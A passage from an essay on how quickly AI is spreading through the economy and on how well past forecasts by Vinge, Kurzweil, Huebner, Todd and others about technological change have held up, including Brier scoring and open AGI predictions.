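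### Reasons to expect faster diffusion

More than a billion people now use AI, four years after ChatGPT appeared. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. They pointed out that the chart compared ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until friends join, and that ChatGPT took another year to reach 200 million. They also noted that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on any given day. They were right to distinguish access from use, but growth continued after the early slowdown, which was a poor guide to where it would level off.

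Customers are also paying for AI. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's "OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen". Its annualized revenue of about $50 billion is well under 0.1 percent of world output, but would pass 1 percent in about three years if it tripled every year. However, Fortune reported in December, in "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating", that annualized revenue had barely changed in two months. It is too early to tell whether growth has paused or is starting to level off, as it would in an S-curve.

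The best argument against Narayanan and Kapoor is that future AI may not need organizations to adapt. An AI that could do everything a remote employee does would read the same emails, use the same software and answer to the same manager. A company could deploy a thousand of them without redesigning anything. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that people like Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly because they want it to be true. The possibility of AI that fits into existing organizations is a good reason to share that suspicion.

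Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors without reorganizing their factories gained little. But power was a small part of a factory's costs, while labor receives more than half of American business output, so a cheap AI substitute for workers would matter a great deal even in a company that didn't reorganize. Licensing laws, liability and customers who want to deal with a person would still be obstacles, and the substitute would do little for manual work.

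So far there is little sign of such substitution on a large scale. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023, roughly 0.1 percent of American jobs. Only about 1,200 came in October. This count misses people companies never hired, and the same analysis finds rising unemployment among young technology workers. A Goldman memo from late October also describes effects spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

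The layoffs may also come all at once. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for recessions. Lichtenberg (2026) also reports, in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, that Goldman expects the present market, with little hiring or firing, to last another year. If this is right, companies could spend years learning to use AI with little visible effect on employment, and then cut many jobs within months. The shock would be sudden even though AI had spread gradually, and anyone who planned by the layoff figures would get almost no warning.

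### How to tell if diffusion is speeding up

The number of people who have tried AI will soon be a poor measure of its spread, because it can't rise much further in the most exposed jobs. The share of work hours spent using AI is a better measure. If that share doubled within a year from 6.3 percent, and time savings rose with it, AI would be spreading much faster than factory electricity did. If daily use stalled near 20 percent while the models kept improving, that would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

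Evidence of reorganization would be more useful still. The Census Bureau could repeat its identically worded questions to see whether firms have gone from using AI in a few functions to using it in most, and from replacing a few tasks to replacing many. If firms are reorganizing, Gallup's 14 percent should also rise. Researchers could randomly assign AI agents to whole teams instead of single programmers, and measure how soon finished products reach customers. This would show whether the meetings, reviews and approvals that follow each task use up the time saved on it.

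The change may appear in new companies before old ones. A firm that starts with AI agents has no departments to redesign, much as a factory built in the 1920s had no steam-driven shafts to remove. If such firms, with a tenth of the usual staff, began to take large numbers of customers from older companies in ordinary industries such as insurance or accounting, AI could transform those industries before the older companies adapted.

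## How forecasts of fast and slow change have scored

Believers in acceleration and their critics have both been attaching dates to their predictions for decades, and many of those dates have passed. Their records are hard to compare because most forecasters word their predictions loosely and many judge their own accuracy.

### What makes a forecast scorable

Nobody can score "computers will transform education", because almost anything that happens will fit it. "By the end of 2030, most American pupils will get most of their lessons from software" has a date and a threshold, so it can fail. It helps even more if the forecaster adds a probability, p. The usual measure is then the Brier score,

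(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time.

A count of correct predictions can mislead, even if the predictions are precise. The programmer Dan Luu, who has graded several professional futurists, notes that a person who makes 500 predictions and gets 4 percent of them right still has 20 successes to advertise. Predictions also tend to succeed or fail together. In the comments on Armstrong (2013), *Assessing Kurzweil*, a volunteer study of Kurzweil's record, one reader imagined somebody making 1,000 predictions about computer speed in consecutive minutes, which would nearly all be right or nearly all wrong.

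Easy predictions also raise the total. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 cars would use intelligent roads for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, which works out to 50 percent correct even though the only bold part failed.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*, shows how a doubter can make forecasts that are easier to check. On the first day of 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that run to 2050, and he reviews them every January. He predicted that some things would happen by a certain year and that others would happen no earlier than a certain year. He still grades his own predictions, but he fixed the dates in advance and readers can check every verdict.

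### Vinge's window

Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. When friends later asked whether the singularity was on schedule, Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, replied that it was still the most likely non-catastrophic outcome within that period.

He was right that it wouldn't happen before his earliest date, and his latest date is four years away. He also expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023, and that date has passed. In 2010 he was talking about creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". AI doesn't meet that standard yet, because although it has solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve, it still fails at some of the debugging that researchers do.

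Vinge's 26-year window is wide, and he never said how surprised he would be if the event fell outside it. But he chose it when computers were thousands of times slower than they are now, and it no longer looks eccentric. If AI in 2030 is far better than people at most things and worse at a few, whether his forecast was right will depend on how strictly people interpret "every".

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

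In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes an earlier review in which he counted only 108 predictions in the same book and marked 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct.

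Outsiders graded Kurzweil's predictions much less generously than he did. Armstrong split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false, and a second group separately did the same. Luu graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, most of them for 2009 or 2019, as strictly as the wording allowed.

| Judge | Predictions | Judged right |
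|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier review | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| Armstrong's second group | 172 | 30% |
| Luu | 59 | 7% |

Kurzweil's percentages include the predictions he called essentially correct, and Armstrong's include those that volunteers rated weakly true. None of the outside figures is very reliable. Luu points out that Armstrong's volunteers came mostly from one online community and made only 506 ratings, about three per statement. In a later study of 105 statements about 2019, 12 percent of the ratings were "true", but when Luu averaged the ratings for each statement, only three statements came out as true and 32 as false.

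Much of the gap comes from how each judge interprets the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he marked this correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. He also predicted that people would typically have a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He got close to a dozen by counting the printer on the desk, and he expected multi-core processors to make up the rest.

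Luu makes the opposite mistake and grades too harshly. Kurzweil predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this false because of the genetic algorithms, but neural networks were the important part, and few people expected them to dominate AI when Kurzweil made the prediction. Luu's score of 7 percent therefore gives Kurzweil no credit for one of his best predictions.

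Kurzweil defends his near misses with a scene from his own film. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor put up $20,000 for a bet on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation. In the film, Kurzweil's computer fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil says his own vision would be the correct one, because his critics think he is wrong by centuries. This is a fair answer to someone who says "never", but it is less useful to a planner, because a small error in the date can mean a large error in the quantity at a given time. Kurzweil had predicted a supercomputer that could perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. IBM planned to start running one in 2012, only three years late, but at the end of 2010 the fastest computer in the world had about an eighth of the predicted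 speed.

Kurzweil has done best on computing. He expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. He expected people to use mainly portable computers, and laptops narrowly outsold desktops worldwide for the first time in the third quarter of 2008. A commenter on Armstrong's study, writing around 2020, thought Kurzweil's predictions about software were much better than those about hardware and biology. Speech recognition and translation apps had arrived, though late, while the carbon nanotubes he expected to replace silicon chips showed no sign of doing so.

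Kurzweil's medical predictions have gone much worse. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years people would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year, so they would have more years left to live as they aged. According to Luu, American life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years a year, and by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. He also marked as correct a prediction that bioengineered treatments would reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease. By his figures, death rates fell by about 11 percent for cancer and 19 percent for heart disease. But he credited better imaging, rather than bioengineered treatments, for much of the progress, and admitted that any effect of the new gene-based cancer drugs would show up only in later statistics.

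He expected driverless cars on the highways by 2009 and, by 2019, a ban on driving there without computer assistance. He also expected virtual reality to include a fully convincing sense of touch. The New Atlantis reports that a review in Forbes found most of his predictions for 2009 wrong, and it highlights his claim that falling prices would spread from computers to nearly the whole economy. American consumer prices instead rose by more than a quarter between 1999 and 2009.

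### Huebner's peak in 1873

Few doubters have been as specific as Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy. *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) took about 7,200 important events in science and technology since the Dark Ages from a published list and divided the number in each year by world population. On his fitted curve, innovation per person peaked in 1873. He estimated that technology had reached 85 percent of its economic limit in 2004, and forecast that it would reach 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038.

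If 85 percent was right, everything people ever invent after 2004 will amount to less than a fifth of what they had invented before. In 2024, Huebner's curve also falls below the best rate of the Dark Ages, three events a year per billion people, or about 24 important events a year worldwide. He said he didn't mean to predict the exact year, and a proper test would require extending the list by the same standard. But AI alone had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. A list maker could count these as hundreds of events or as one, but even a strict list maker would struggle to keep all of science and technology down to two dozen entries a year.

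His other evidence, which is easier to check, was the number of patents granted to Americans per head of population. This rate had peaked in 1916 and looked to him more like a bell curve than an exponential. Reason (2005) noted at the time that the rate had halved by 1985 and then recovered to 75 percent of its peak by 1999. It kept rising, and in 2019 Americans received more than 160,000 patents, or about 500 per million people, compared with less than 400 at the old peak. By his own measure, the decline had ended before he published. The rise doesn't show that innovation has sped up, because patent law has also changed a great deal, as the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* points out.

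Dividing by world population causes a further problem. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argued that innovators are a shrinking share of the world's population. If the population of a poor country with few laboratories doubles, Huebner's rate falls even if inventors are as productive as before. Huebner says that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, so the per-person decline he reports is compatible with acceleration in the total. He also named AI as one of the inventions that might reverse the trend. This makes his forecast harder to refute, but it was good judgment.

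Luu took a quick look at well-known pessimists and found them no more accurate than the optimists. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When they didn't, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s", and he later denied having made any predictions. Experts who stay closer to their own field can also be too dismissive. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

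### Doubters of AI

Skeptics about AI once had the better record. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organizers hoped to make major progress on machine intelligence in one summer, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on the field in the 1960s. Dreyfus was largely right that the methods of his day would stall, but his success is much weaker evidence about neural networks, which work differently.

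The recent record is very different. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that it would happen soon, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy". In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, although formal validation could take several years.

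A median of 2054 leaves a 50 percent chance of an earlier date. If we assume a constant yearly risk, the researchers' forecast implied about a 4 percent chance that the event would happen by September 2026. A single miss like this could be bad luck, but it was one of many forecasts that put events too late.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and their errors were slight. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

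| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard math problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
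| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd expected faster AI progress than most people did and still missed badly on FrontierMath, where he forecast that AI would reach 97 percent in 2030. He seems to have done even worse on the Millennium problems. He gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution holds up. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

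He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one. He had also misread benchmark scores. A rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as big a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, but someone who sees it as only two points will expect the next step to add two more. These low scores were the early part of an S-curve, and people who misread them expected too little progress.

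Todd chose the measures and scored his own forecasts. Several of the measures also rise together, so they provide fewer independent tests than they seem to. But his forecasts have numbers and dates, and he reports his failures. Most futurists don't do both. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, so they did not underestimate change in every area. Todd's forecast for the revenue of leading AI companies, a median of $225 billion by the end of this year, may turn out too high.

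The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict him. This small, anonymous website tracks 12 of the boldest public predictions about AI, and five had come due by mid-August. Only the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The other four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90 percent of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

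The two records conflict less than they appear to. The ledger covers the loudest claims, which usually come from the most optimistic people, and it counts predictions that come true a little late as wrong. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the prediction about code. By May 2026, AI was writing over 80 percent of the code Anthropic approved, so at his own company he was off by perhaps a year. Kurzweil would call that essentially correct, but a critic who rejects Kurzweil's near misses should reject this one too. The forecast about radiologists was much further off. Like Kurzweil's medical predictions, it concerned a field where change depends on more than AI's ability.

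### From eighteen months to thirty years

Todd's results cover a year and a half, while the singularity Kurzweil predicts is nineteen years away and many plans run longer. Small errors in the assumed growth rate compound over such periods. Suppose AI doubles in ability, on some agreed scale, every ten months, and a forecaster assumes twelve. The forecast is about 19 percent too low after 18 months, but after thirty years the true figure is 64 times the forecast.

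The trend can also end. If a method has a 90 percent chance of staying accurate through each 18-month period, and the periods are independent, it has about a 12 percent chance of staying accurate through the twenty periods in thirty years. The 1960 population formula stayed close to the truth for thirty years but was far off thirty years after that.

Few people have collected good evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for records of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, to help a charitable foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, decide how far to trust its own. He found it hard to learn much from them because forecasters had often been too vague to judge and had rarely said how confident they were. Even when a forecast was precise, the facts needed to check it could be hard to find. The foundation also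 noted that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on a few chosen anecdotes.

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they called "very likely" before the end of the century. The list is one of the better test cases for technology forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, chose the book because it was among the most famous and respected works of its kind. In "What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?" (2002), Richard Albright reported that a panel of experts judged fewer than half of the forecasts to have come true in time, but about 80 percent of those for computers and communications.

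This is the same division as in Kurzweil's record, over a period more than three times as long. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, since far more than half of the events they listed as "very likely" should have happened. But forecasters could see roughly what a technology would make possible where engineers had steadily improved it for decades. Their success with computers is the best reason to take a long trend in AI seriously, but it gives much less support to the assumption that medicine, transport and the rest of life will keep pace.

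The political scientist Philip Tetlock, who studied superforecasters, is more pessimistic. Luu quotes his finding that the accuracy of expert predictions "declined toward chance five years out". Tetlock's experts were predicting politics and economics, where a single protest can bring down a government. Luu thinks it is easier to predict whether a technical trend will continue, and found that the people who did this well, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their subject in great detail. But Luu chose those examples from memory, so he may have remembered more successes than failures.

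AI may eventually help with forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. He says researchers still need to find out how much of this skill carries over to other kinds of questions. Forecasts about 2056 will be especially hard to test because nobody can check them for thirty years.

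Short records tell us about long forecasts mostly when those forecasts say something won't happen. A forecast that AI won't do something before 2050 can fail next year, while a forecast that it will do so by 2050 can't fail until 2050. When progress is fast, we therefore learn of the doubters' mistakes first. In late 2026 we already know that many people put AI milestones decades too late, but not how many of today's confident forecasts for the 2040s are decades too early.

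### Forecasts still open

Some forecasts by leaders in the field can be checked much sooner. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs Google's DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, according to an October 2026 report in The Free Press Journal, "'It's Soon'". By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He gave no probability, but his forecast extends no later than October 2029.

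His co-founder Shane Legg is more precise. Digg's "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot" reported his estimate in November. In 2011 he had already told an interviewer there was a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. If minimal AGI arrives in time, Legg will get a Brier score of 0.12, and a skeptic who says 10 percent will get 0.81. If it doesn't, Legg will get 0.42 and the skeptic 0.01. One result won't be enough to show which of them is the better forecaster, because events with a 65 percent chance fail to happen about a third of the time.

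People will probably argue about whether artificial general intelligence has arrived. Hassabis has suggested testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The test is concrete, but an AI could pass it and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs. It could also fail, as nearly all people would, and still be able to do most of those jobs. Kurzweil and Kapor negotiated elaborate rules for their bet 27 years before it was due, whereas Legg's forecast is due in 13 months.
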